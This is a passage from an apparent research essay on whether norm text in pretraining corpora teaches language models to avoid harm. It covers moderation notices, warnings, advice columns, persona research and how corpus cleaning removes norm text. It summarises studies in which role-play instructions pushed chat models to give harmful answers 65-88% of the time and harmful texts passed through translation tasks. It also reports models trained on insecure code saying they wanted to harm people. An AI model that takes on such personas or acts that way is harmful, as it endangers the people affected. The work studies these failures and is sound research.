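Posted rules often don't state the consequences of breaking them. In Fiesler and colleagues' sample, about a fifth of the rules dealt with enforcement or penalties, most often removal of the post or a ban, and nearly half of the subreddits with rules mentioned no consequences. Only 1,103 of the 67,545 rules that Leibmann and colleagues collected explicitly mention banning. A model learns how communities treat offenders more from the notices moderators post when they step in than from the rules themselves.

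Such a notice might read, "I'm locking this thread. Two people have posted the driver's workplace, and we don't do that here." It states an act and the reason for it. The notice appears in this thread but not in the one about roadworks, so a model that has already detected the risk to the driver will assign it a higher probability.

Moderators also remove many harmless posts, so a sanction alone doesn't show that a post was harmful. The severity of the sanction may help. Someone who forgot a tag can expect to be invited to post again, while someone who made a threat can expect a permanent ban. Distinguishing the two offences helps a model predict which response comes next, even if the posted rules list them side by side.

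Sanctions can also reveal norms that nobody has written down. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) used moderation data from 97 subreddits to extract the criteria that moderators apply in practice but don't publish. Of these subreddits, 95 had at least 10,000 training examples. The researchers had both the posts and the moderators' decisions, but an ordinary web page often shows a moderator's notice without the comment that provoked it.

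The report of a disciplinary hearing may spend ten pages on what a surgeon did, who suffered for it and what a careful surgeon would have done, and then announce a suspension. Court judgments and accident inquiries are similar. There are fewer of these documents than moderators' notices, but each one describes the act, the harm and the response.

### Warnings

Product labels, medicine leaflets and safety manuals pair an act with the injury it could cause. Bleach labels, for example, warn against mixing bleach with acidic cleaners because this releases chlorine gas. The harms are mostly physical, such as poisoning, burns, electric shocks, falls and choking, which forum rules rarely cover. Warnings also state the dangers that recipes leave out.

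Many American warnings begin with a label for how severe the harm is. Under the ANSI Z535 standard for safety signs, "Danger" means that a hazard will kill or seriously injure someone who doesn't avoid it, "Warning" means that it could, and "Caution" is for minor or moderate injuries. When a manual describes the hazard before the label, or repeats the warning on a later page, a model that can estimate the severity is more likely to predict the right label.

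Some warnings, such as "Do not tumble dry" on a jumper, have nothing to do with injury. Many others are so standardised that a model can reproduce them without understanding the danger. A warning that helps a parent keep dangerous cleaners apart can also help a poisoner choose which ones to combine. Only the words "do not" make it a norm, and a model could represent the chemistry in great detail while giving those words little weight.

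### A letter to an advice column

Advice columns put a messy situation and a judgement about it next to each other, often with reasons. The harms they deal with are the ones people do to those they know, such as betrayal, neglect, cruelty and recklessness. Take an invented letter:

> My sister left her six-year-old with me for the weekend and said he can't have nuts. I think she fusses, so I gave him a biscuit with ground almonds in it. He was fine, but when I told her she stopped speaking to me. Was I wrong?

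The reply begins, "You were wrong to test a child's allergy on the child. He could have stopped breathing."

Now suppose the same column prints a second letter. In it, the aunt throws the almond biscuits away, the boy cries all evening, and the grandmother who baked them stops speaking to her. The reply begins, "You were right to throw them out."

Assume, to keep things simple, that the word after "You were" is always either "wrong" or "right", that the two are equally common in this column, and that each is a single token. With natural logarithms in the −log *p* penalty, three models would fare as follows:

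- A model that can't tell the letters apart gives each word a probability of 0.5. Its penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on both letters.
- A model that goes by whether the child ended up upset gives 0.9 to "right" for the first letter, because the boy was fine, and 0.9 to "wrong" for the second, because he cried. It is mistaken both times, and its penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30.
- A model that judges the risk to the boy gives 0.9 to the correct word in each case, for a penalty of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

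Over many letters, training favours whatever internal distinctions lead to the third set of predictions. The useful facts here are that nuts can kill a child with an allergy and that the aunt took that risk on the boy's behalf. The boy's mood is misleading, and a relative has stopped speaking to the aunt in both letters, so that detail doesn't help.

The same judgement helps the model predict the rest of the reply. After "You were wrong to", the model has to predict which act the columnist objects to, and "test a child's allergy" is a better guess than "fall out with your sister". The next sentence gives the reason, which is easier to predict if the model has already worked out what could have happened.

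Real letters offer more shortcuts than this pair. People in the wrong may sound defensive, as the aunt does when she says that her sister fusses, and a model could learn to recognize the tone instead of the harm. It could also learn that a particular columnist nearly always sides with the children. Such shortcuts work only some of the time, so a model can lower its penalty further by also judging the act. One would have to test a particular model to find out how far it goes beyond them.

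Readers also judge each other in public, far more often than columnists do. On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, and others reply with an abbreviated verdict and usually some explanation. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) gathered 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts from about six months of posts. They chose real quarrels over fiction and non-fiction partly because of reporting bias. The median story had eight verdicts. In the portion for which they give frequencies, 54.4% of verdicts blamed the other person, 29.8% blamed the poster, 8.9% blamed nobody, 4.8% blamed everybody, and 2.1% asked for more information.

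A model that ignored every story and always predicted verdicts at these frequencies would have an average penalty of about 1.13 per verdict. To do better on the first reply, it has to use the story. Later replies are easier to predict because the model can use the earlier verdicts and predict more of the same, so a thread with 200 verdicts provides much less than 200 times the incentive of a single verdict to judge the quarrel.

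*Scruples* also shows that the harm is often slight. Lourie and colleagues paired actions from the stories and asked crowd workers which was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought it was worse to ask a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Judgements like these probably teach a model more about consideration than about danger. They also vary from person to person. The researchers treat this variation as a feature of ethical judgement rather than as noise, so their task is to predict how opinion divides, which is close to what a base model does anyway.

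Verdicts like these can teach a model about values even though pretraining rewards only prediction. In a related essay, *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that human values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They also argue that language models can already judge the morality of complicated actions. A forum post in reply, *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, agrees that a capable AI should find human values easy to understand, but objects that "knowing what humans want doesn't make AI care". The objection is sound, but it doesn't undermine the abundance argument, which depends only on the knowledge being there for later training to use.

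### Norms that readers supply

Many passages imply a norm without stating it, and people can usually say what it is. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 came from r/confessions, a subreddit where people tell personal stories, 30,000 from r/AmItheAsshole, 30,000 from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 from the headlines of Dear Abby, an American advice column. The researchers asked crowd workers to write one to five rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. For "Punching someone", one rule is that it is unacceptable to injure a person. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them unique. They then labelled the rules by, among other things, how bad the act is, whether it is legal, and whether the rule concerns care and harm or some other part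 of morality.

This supports the reply to reporting bias that unstated norms leave traces in text. From the headline "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home", workers inferred that you should respect other people's property and own up to breaking something. Another Dear Abby headline, "Breakup Letter to Soldier Could Jeopardize Comrades in Arms", states a possible consequence directly. But the workers drew the rules from their own knowledge, and a person who already knows the norms can supply one for almost any situation. *Social Chemistry 101* therefore can't show that a reader who started with only the text would arrive at the same rules.

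The sizes of these collections also don't show how common such text is, because the researchers chose sources where norms are dense and stopped when they had enough or the source ran out. Forbes and colleagues used every suitable Dear Abby headline they could find, which was only 12,000. The stories in *Scruples* contain about 13.5 million tokens, roughly one part in 740,000 of a ten-trillion-token corpus, but they cover half a year of a single forum and leave out the text of the replies. PrivaSeer comes closest to providing a share, at about one policy for every 2,600 pages in the archive that the researchers searched. That figure is rough and covers only English policies with a recognisable web address, and most of the text in such policies isn't about harm. An estimate for harm-avoidance norms as a whole would have to start from pages drawn at random from a real pretraining corpus.

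## The case that only the refusing assistant is scarce

Most text about norms concerns how someone other than the writer should behave. A forum rule addresses the members, a bleach label addresses whoever is holding the bottle, and a columnist judges what someone else has already done. An assistant, by contrast, has to decide what to do itself when someone asks it for something harmful. This suggests a middle position between scarcity and abundance, in which human text teaches a model what harm is and that people should avoid it, but seldom shows a speaker who answers any stranger's requests and declines some of them. If that is right, weak labels only have to indicate who is speaking, because the model has already learned about harm.

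### One question, three speakers

What counts as a good prediction of the next lines in a text depends on the setting. Consider the question "What could I put in his tea so he sleeps until morning?" If a gangster in a thriller asks it, his henchman agrees to take care of it. If it opens a chapter of a chemistry textbook, the next paragraph explains what sedatives do. If a customer asks a pharmacist, the pharmacist asks who the tea is for and whether that person knows about the plan.

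A base model therefore has to estimate who is speaking, and its chance of refusing is an average over the candidates:

P(refusal) = Σ P(speaker | text so far) × P(refusal | speaker, text so far)

In an invented example, the text so far makes the next speaker a henchman with probability 0.30, a textbook writer with 0.65 and a pharmacist with 0.05. The henchman refuses 1% of the time, the textbook writer never and the pharmacist 80% of the time. The model then refuses with probability 0.003 + 0.04, or about 4%. If training on more norm text made the pharmacist refuse every time, the total would rise only to about 5%. But if the prompt made the speaker a pharmacist with probability 0.90, and split the rest evenly between the other two, the model would refuse about 72% of the time without having learned the norm any better.

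*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character. The paper has a base model complete a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict that reference, a model has to represent both what David owes Linda and that he won't give it to her.

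### People whose job includes saying no

Human text does contain people who serve strangers and sometimes turn them away. The table compares typical cases with a chat assistant.

| Speaker | Who asks | What the speaker knows about the asker | What the speaker refuses | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | A patient, often with a prescription | Name, prescriber, often other medicines | A dangerous dose, a forged prescription | Danger to the patient, the law |
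| Librarian | Anyone who comes in | Often nothing, by choice | Other readers' records, and only rarely information | Privacy |
| Locksmith | Someone locked out | Face, address, often proof of identity | Opening a door for someone with no apparent right to enter | Risk of burglary |
| Translator | A client with a text | The text, and usually the client's name | Some harmful material, under at least one professional code | Harm to the public, the law |
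| Customer service agent | Anyone who rings or writes | Account details, after security questions | Refunds outside the policy, access to other people's accounts | Company policy, risk of fraud |
| Chat assistant | Anyone with access | Often only the conversation | Help with seriously hurting someone | What some of the people who ask might do |

Every part of the assistant's role appears in some other row, but no other row has all of them. Librarians and customer service agents serve anyone, but they rarely refuse because an answer would injure someone. Pharmacists and locksmiths do refuse for that reason, and they can usually find out more first. A locksmith can ask the woman who feeds the neighbour's cat for a message from the neighbour, and a pharmacist can ring the doctor. An assistant can ask questions too, but a burglar can type the same reassuring answer as the woman.

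An assistant's refusal is more like a publisher's decision about what to print than a judgement about one customer, because everybody who types the same words will get much the same reply. Authors and editors constantly face the same problem, and they mostly solve it by leaving things out without saying so. A training corpus barely records these omissions.

The closest human match to a refusing assistant may be an expert on a web forum who answers an anonymous question with "I'm not explaining that here, somebody could get hurt." The expert knows nothing about the asker and refuses in writing because the answer could cause harm. But most people who feel uneasy about a forum question can scroll past it, whereas an assistant has to produce some reply.

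Web text also mostly describes professional refusals rather than quoting them. A professional code or training manual describes what a pharmacist should do, and a customer may complain in a review that the pharmacist wouldn't fill a prescription, but few people transcribe the conversation at the counter. Novels, role-play exercises and published customer service chats do contain some refusal dialogue.

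These professions weaken the claim of scarcity if "scarce" means that a model has nothing to build on, since it could combine the librarian's openness to strangers with the pharmacist's caution. They do less to provide a rule for what to refuse when the speaker cannot check who is asking. That rule is part of both the norm and the role, so the middle position is slightly wrong to treat only the speaker as missing.

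### A character with a thin script

In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) discusses the nature and history of the assistant character. One reader took the core insight to be that the character started out highly underspecified, and that what people say about language models then filled in part of it. Another reader compared the model's task to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. A writer might know the climate of the xyzzy's planet and its usual sayings but have no idea what it thinks of video games, so the writer makes something up and builds on it.

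A script that describes the character only as a "helpful AI" also doesn't determine what it does about the tea. The model has to draw the answer from other text, and text containing norms includes some good ones. A third reply is that without any data on how an agent should treat dangerous actions, it would be much harder to train one that reliably takes the safer course.

Text describing how an assistant should behave has also become more plentiful. Chris Leong, another commenter, points out that developers now put much more effort into written specifications of a model's behavior. The pseudonymous commenter janus argues that traces of earlier chatbots in later corpora influence new models more than any particular discussion does. If so, the shortage was clearest for the first assistants. A recent corpus presumably contains many chatbot refusals, but people didn't write them, so they are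 weak evidence of what a model would learn from human text alone.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic formulate this idea more precisely as the persona selection model. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters. Assistant training then refines one of them, and that character's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea as their own, but they gather evidence for it, including several results relevant to norms and speakers.

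In 2021, researchers at Anthropic made a rudimentary assistant from a model with no assistant training by showing it fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully and letting it continue a fifteenth. Another team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never been trained on an example of Pangolin doing so. A description of what a speaker does can therefore change what the model does when it plays that speaker. By analogy, a rule such as "pharmacists refuse this" might affect a model playing a pharmacist but have little effect on one that isn't. However, answering in German is much simpler than judging when to refuse, and the statement named the same character the model later played.

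In a third set of experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. The models then said they wanted to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They stopped doing so when the researchers kept essentially the same code but changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that putting a security hole in someone's program unasked implies a malicious character, while writing one on request is compatible with being helpful.

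Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this model explains. They also warn that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is. The available characters also include bad ones. A language model that has learned it is playing an AI may draw on fictional AIs such as HAL 9000, which refuses a request in order to kill someone.

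### The assistant's neighbours

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open chat models represent characters internally: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions in every role under five differently worded instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers kept the responses in which the model took on the role, as judged by another language model, and averaged the activations for each role. They then computed the directions along which these averages differed most.

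The main direction ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It was similar in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 between models. The ordinary assistant sat near the consultants' end, 3% of the way in from the edge of the range the roles covered. Lu and colleagues define a closely related direction, the assistant axis, as the model's average activation when it responds as the ordinary assistant minus the average over the roles.

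They also ranked roles by similarity to the ordinary assistant. "Generalist" was among the five nearest in all three models, and "interpreter" and "synthesizer" were on two of the lists. The lists also include teachers, reviewers and facilitators. Only "moderator", on Qwen's list, plainly involves telling people no.

To test whether the axis exists before assistant training, Lu and colleagues took it from chat models and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They collected 400 completions of each opening, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", at each steering strength. With stronger steering towards the assistant, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a spiritual purpose. The self-descriptions also mentioned more agreeable traits, such as friendliness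 and kindness.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from "helpful and harmless human personas" in base models. The evidence for "helpful" is good, but the evidence for "harmless" is weaker because nobody in this test asked the therapist or the consultant for anything dangerous. A friendly consultant might well answer the question about the tea. The two base models also date from 2024, so their corpora probably included some chatbot transcripts, and the experiment can't separate the influence of those transcripts from that of human professionals.

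When the researchers simply asked the chat models harmful questions, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When they first told the models to play a character likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. The instructions presumably didn't erase what the models had learned about harm. Most of the models' restraint seems to have been specific to the assistant role and to have disappeared when they played someone else, though the instructions may also have partly pressured them to comply.

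Pushing the activations back towards the assistant made harmful answers much less common. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model gave a harmless version of what the user wanted. When asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, for instance, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism and cyber attacks. If an assistant avoids most harm this way, it is more like a teacher or counsellor who redirects people than a pharmacist who turns them away, and such teachers and counsellors may be easier to find in human text.

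In another test, Qwen answered an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models tested. But angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, and the demons gave more harmful answers. So a model can also be harmless when it plays other characters, if their stories make them harmless.

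### The translator's duty to refuse

Translation is one way to check whether a professional norm carries over to an assistant doing the same work. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as a text on making weapons. They argue that a professional would therefore refuse such a text, and they tested whether language models do.

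Chu and colleagues used a model trained to comply with any request to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence. They combined each text with nine harmless tasks, such as translating, summarising or explaining it, and gave all 12,213 combinations to each of nine chat models. They labelled the responses with OpenAI's moderation classifier. On translation, 51.2% of the responses were harmful on average, and 95.6% were for Qwen3. Over all nine tasks, the rate ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-5.2 at 35.5% and Gemini 3 Pro at 38.9%. Four of the nine were open models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some were already years old, although Chu and colleagues describe them all as frontier models.

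The comparison with people is less secure than the figures for models. Chu and colleagues didn't give the texts to human translators, and a code only describes what its members should do. Some interpreters have the opposite duty, such as those in court, who normally have to translate even a vile threat faithfully. A historian or a content moderator may also need hate speech translated, but the classifier can count an accurate translation as harmful whatever its purpose.

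The high rates could mean that the translator's norm failed to carry over to the assistant. Chu and colleagues suspect a gap in the training data. They read 500 samples from a large public collection of human preference judgements and found none that resembled a translation task. The rates could also reflect a deliberate choice. The user already has the text, so translating it usually adds less danger than writing it would, and a developer could reasonably let an assistant process material that it shouldn't write. If so, a looser policy rather than worse training might explain why GPT-5.2's rate is higher than the older GPT-4 Turbo's 21.7%.

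Two follow-up experiments on 94 hateful texts provide a little more evidence. In the first, the researchers told six of the models to check whether the text was safe before translating it. The rate of harmful responses fell below 5% in five of them, and from 100% to 27.7% in the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models also acted in line with their own verdicts more than 93% of the time. So they could recognise the harm and act on it, but often didn't do so unasked. This is consistent with a norm that failed to carry over, but also with a deliberate policy, since a user who requests a safety check has asked for stricter treatment.

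The second experiment, which mixed hateful passages with harmless ones in varying proportions, is more informative. Four models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, produced harmful translations 29 to 49 percentage points more often when a tenth of the text was hateful than when all of it was. Models with a policy of translating whatever the user supplies would do so at any proportion. These four seem to have something like the translator's norm but apply it unreliably, unless they took the mixtures for news reports that quoted hate speech. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything at any proportion, which could be either neglect or choice. The behavior of the nine models probably doesn't have a single explanation, and their developers' written policies on user-supplied text would be better evidence than more refusal counts.

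Chu and colleagues suggest that a model could look up the translators' code before it starts and then follow its principles. They didn't test this, but it would turn a description of what translators do into an instruction to the model, which is how proponents of the middle position recommend using norm text.

### What a role costs

Defenders of the abundance argument can grant that the assistant is scarce but reply that a role is easy to add once a model knows the norms. Fourteen sample conversations were enough to produce a rudimentary assistant. The commenter evhub, replying to nostalgebraist, suggests why even a poor start may not matter. If a model could play only a good character or a bad one, evhub argues, more text about misbehaving AI might shift the balance by a couple of bits, multiplying the odds of the bad one by about four, but assistant training exerts far more pressure than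 that. By the same reasoning, a shortage of refusing assistants in the corpus would be a minor problem.

Another reply is that many different characters would behave identically throughout training, and pretraining may determine which of them the model ends up with. One character might refuse the question about the tea because it recognises a plan to drug a man, and another because it refuses anything about sedatives. Both would refuse the gangster, but only the second would refuse a nurse with a routine question about sedatives. Weak labels that reward both equally can't determine which one the model learns, so it matters how easily the model can represent the first character's reason. The norm text may help more with this than we would expect from how easy the role is to train.

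People on the scarcity side have a more basic objection, that a norm isn't harmlessness unless it governs the speaker's own conduct. This is close to the reply to Belrose and Pope that knowing what people want doesn't make an AI care about it. The objection is right about a finished assistant, but a model that has already learned the norms may still need less teaching than one that hasn't.

The norms save less teaching if a model has to learn separately for each kind of task that they apply to its own conduct. The translation results suggest that a model that has learned this for direct requests may not apply it to other tasks. The role-play results suggest that a lesson learned with little training may also be easy to undo, and Lu and colleagues conclude that current training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona.

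## How much relevant norm text reaches a training corpus

Developers throw away most of a web crawl before they train on it, so a norm can be common on the web and still rare in a corpus. The amount of useful norm text is a product of three factors:

relevant norm text = norm text on the web × fraction that survives cleaning × fraction about harms an assistant could do

Cleaning removes most text of every kind, so the fraction of norm text that survives means little unless we compare it with the fraction of all text that survives. If cleaning keeps an eighth of all text but only a sixteenth of the norm text, the norms' share of the corpus halves. Their share stays the same if cleaning keeps an eighth of both, even though seven-eighths of the norm text is gone.

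### Formats likely to hold norms

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified the pages of a web corpus by topic and format. They cleaned and deduplicated 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, which left 200 billion. They used Llama 3.1 405B to assign one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats to each of about 100,000 pages similar to those in the corpus. They then trained two small classifiers on those labels and used them to label the whole corpus.

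The researchers also applied two quality filters, each of which keeps 30 billion tokens from the highest-scoring pages. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them by resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table lists the formats that seem most likely to contain norm text.

| Format | What it includes | Share of corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
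|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment section | Discussion forums, comments under news and blogs | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorial | Recipes, how-to guides, DIY instructions | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Q&A forum | Sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Legal notices | Terms of service, privacy policies, disclaimers, licences | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Together these formats supply 13.3% of the tokens, but that isn't an estimate of norm text. Most comments are about subjects such as football, politics or home improvement. The total also leaves out norm text in other formats, because each page gets only one format. A warning on a product page counts as part of the product page, and a columnist's verdict counts as journalism. Personal blogs, the largest format at 22.9%, must contain many judgements about how people behave. The figure for legal notices is also unreliable, because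 the format classifier agreed with the large model on only 91.8% of the pages about which the large model was confident, and an error rate of 8% could badly distort a category that holds less than 1% of the text.

The DCLM-fasttext quality filter raises the combined share of the four formats to 20.2%, while the FineWeb-Edu filter leaves it at 12.5%. Both cut legal notices, from 1.2 billion tokens in the full corpus to about 60 million with FineWeb-Edu and 30 million with DCLM-fasttext. These cuts matter less for the abundance argument than they seem to, because most of the text in legal notices has little to do with harm.

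FineWeb-Edu's effect on topics may matter more. Its filter cuts social life, which covers family, friends and relationships, from 4.8% of the corpus to 1.3%, and raises health from 6.5% to 14.3%. Letters about thoughtless relatives probably become rarer, and warnings about doses more common. Filtering for educational text therefore also changes which harms the training text covers.

Comment sections about social life give a rough estimate of how much text consists of ordinary people discussing each other's conduct. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent in the unfiltered corpus. If so, these comment sections make up about 4.8% × 8.3%, or 0.4%, of it, which is 800 million tokens. The true figure could be higher, because people may discuss relationships on forums more often than they discuss other subjects there.

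### Share and absolute amount

A ten-trillion-token corpus with the same mix of pages would contain 60 billion tokens of legal notices. For comparison, all of C4, a web corpus that researchers used to train the language model T5, contains 156 billion tokens (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*).

As with the Facebook posts about care and harm, such a large amount of text makes a pattern easier to detect but not more prominent. Prominence should depend more on the text's share of the corpus, because that share limits how much a concept can improve the model's predictions overall.

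Suppose, for illustration, that representing harm lowers the penalty by 0.05 per token in legal notices and makes no difference elsewhere. If legal notices make up 0.6% of the tokens, the average reduction across the corpus is 0.006 × 0.05, or 0.0003, per token, however big the corpus is. A concept that lowers the penalty by 0.05 per token throughout the corpus, such as whether the writer is formal or chatty, gives a reduction about 167 times as large. A model with limited capacity would therefore lower its penalty more by representing formality first.

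This calculation undercounts the text on which the concept of harm is useful, because the concept also helps a model predict text that states no norms. For example, knowing that a character has swallowed poison helps a model predict the next page of a novel.

A concept that is rare overall can be prominent wherever it applies. Someone who collects weak labels for harmful and harmless requests shows the model only texts in which harm is at issue. The main alternatives to harm are then other ways of sorting the same requests, such as by politeness or legality, and it may not matter much that recipes and match reports take up most of the corpus. If so, the most informative figure would be the share of harm-avoidance norms among texts about risky or hurtful acts, which is harder to measure than the share of a page format.

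### What the cleaning rules delete

C4 is drawn from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, which held 1.4 trillion tokens of English. Its filters delete any line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in closing punctuation, and any page with fewer than five sentences. They also delete lines containing phrases such as "terms of use" or "privacy policy".

These filters tend to remove list items. For example, a forum's rules might include "Be civil", "No personal attacks" and "Do not post anyone's home address." The filters drop the first line because it is too short and the second because it has no full stop. They keep the third only if enough other sentences on the page also pass. Prose that explains why the forum bans posting home addresses is much more likely to be kept, and a model probably learns more from it.

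The rule on policy phrases mainly removes sentences in which a document refers to itself, along with some that apply the document, such as a moderator's "We took this down because it broke our terms of use." It keeps clauses such as "You may not threaten other users", which contains neither phrase.

C4's word blocklist removes more of this text. It drops a whole page if the page contains a single listed word, such as "sex" or "porn". A forum's rules page is lost if it says "Please don't post porn", and a guide to sexual consent can hardly avoid using a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 blocked pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

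The blocklist removed about 30 million pages, which made up 8% of the pages that had passed the other rules but contained 21% of the tokens. The average blocked page was about three times as long as the average page that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to include a listed word. If so, court judgments and long comment threads would be especially likely to be removed, and both tend to describe in detail what somebody did wrong.

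The loss also affects some groups more than others. According to a dialect classifier, the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Norms that people express mostly in the first two dialects are therefore rarer in C4 than on the web. Dodge and colleagues recommend against such blocklists.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, filtered pages by web address rather than with a word list, because word lists can easily block medical and legal pages. They used a list of 4.6 million banned sites and a score for suspicious words in the address. Nearly all the banned sites are pornographic, and only 390 are listed under hate and aggression. So the corpus keeps most of the abuse on ordinary sites and most of the rules against it.

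Their line rules are meant to remove menus, counters and sign-in prompts, but some would also remove safety warnings. One rule discards any line written mainly in capital letters, and another discards any line with a single word. A manual that prints "DANGER" on one line and "KEEP AWAY FROM OPEN FLAMES" on the next would lose both. If the deleted or edited lines hold more than 5% of a page's words, the rules discard the whole page, which could happen to a sheet of capitalised warnings.

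Other norm text is removed for reasons unrelated to its content. Penedo and colleagues extracted only the main text of each page and tried to leave out menus, headers and footers. This may also have removed rules that forums post in a sidebar. They excluded Reddit, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and a large archive of American court opinions so that other developers could add curated copies of such sources without duplication. Whether a model's training data includes Reddit's rules or a judge's reasoning then depends on what else its developer adds.

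Wettig and colleagues followed the cleaning practice of DCLM, a 2024 project for comparing ways to select training data, which took its rules from RefinedWeb rather than C4. They didn't exclude Reddit or the other curated sources. Their figure of 0.6% for legal notices therefore describes a corpus that wasn't filtered with C4's word list, and the share in C4 may well be lower. Outsiders often can't tell how commercial corpora were prepared. Penedo and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists several preparation steps for the private ones as "unknown".

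### Copies of the same warning

Much of the text on the web is duplicated, and developers remove copies because repetition makes a model more likely to memorise text instead of learning from it. This affects norm text more than most text because companies copy policies and warnings from one another.

Penedo and colleagues first looked for pages that are nearly the same. They treated each page as the set of five-token sequences it contains, and measured the similarity of two pages *A* and *B* as

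*s* = (number of sequences in both) / (number of sequences in either)

Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so they used MinHash, which computes a short fingerprint of each page. With their settings, the chance of catching a pair with similarity *s* is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

At a similarity of 0.8 this gives 99.4%, at 0.75 it gives 76%, and at 0.6 less than 2%.

Suppose two companies use the same 1,000-token privacy policy and change only the company's name, which is one token long and occurs 20 times. Each occurrence alters five of the policy's roughly 1,000 five-token sequences, so about 100 differ. The two policies then share roughly 900 of the 1,100 sequences found in either one, which makes *s* about 0.82, and MinHash will almost certainly flag them as near-duplicates. Two forums that ban publishing home addresses, each in its own words, share hardly any five-token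 sequences, so both pages stay in the corpus.

Penedo and colleagues kept one page from each group of near-copies. The eight largest groups each held hundreds of thousands of pages, and they included copies of a cookie notice and of a retailer's offer of help to disabled customers. The researchers processed the crawl in 100 separate parts, so up to 100 copies of a template could still remain.

They then searched for passages of at least 50 tokens that were identical on different pages, and this time they deleted every copy. If thousands of pharmacies print the same paragraph about keeping tablets away from children on otherwise different pages, this step removes the paragraph from all of them, but it keeps the same advice when a pharmacist has written it in their own words.

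Deduplication reduces the amount of norm text more than it reduces what a model can learn from that text, because a model could predict most of the copies from memory. Standard warnings about rare dangers may be an exception, since few people rewrite them.

### What moderators take away

In a discussion forum, a hurtful comment followed by a sanction would be the clearest example of a norm, but moderators often remove one or both before a crawler copies the page.

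Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, had to work around this to study the norms that Reddit's moderators enforce. For ten months from May 2016, they saved comments as people posted them, then checked each one again 24 hours later. If a moderator had removed a comment, the site displayed only "[removed]", and the researchers recovered the original from their own log. They found 4.6 million removed comments this way.

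A crawler does not keep a log of moderators' removals. If it visits a thread after a moderator has removed an abusive comment, it records only a placeholder, from which a model can learn that somebody broke a rule but not how. If it visits before the removal, it records the abuse and no sign that anyone objected. A model can learn from the sanction only if the moderator explained the problem in the thread and either left the comment up or described it.

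Explanations of why comments were removed may also disappear. About 100,000 of the removed comments came from AutoModerator, a bot that tells users why it has taken something down. Another million were replies to removed comments, which moderators often remove along with the original. Some of those replies presumably criticized the author. Moderators also miss some abuse, which stays up without any response. The crawl therefore collects mostly acceptable comments and a little abuse, with much less of the judgement that distinguishes them.

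Some evidence of removed posts survives, because people complain about removals, journalists quote abusive posts and courts describe them at length. Communities that judge conduct, such as r/AmItheAsshole, also tend to keep the story and the verdicts on the same page.

### Site-wide and local norms

The removed comments show what moderators act on, which may differ from their written rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded the bot's comments and replies to removed comments, then studied the 2.8 million removals from the 100 subreddits with the most removals. They trained a classifier for each subreddit to distinguish its removed comments from those that stayed, then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment to predict which other subreddits would have removed it.

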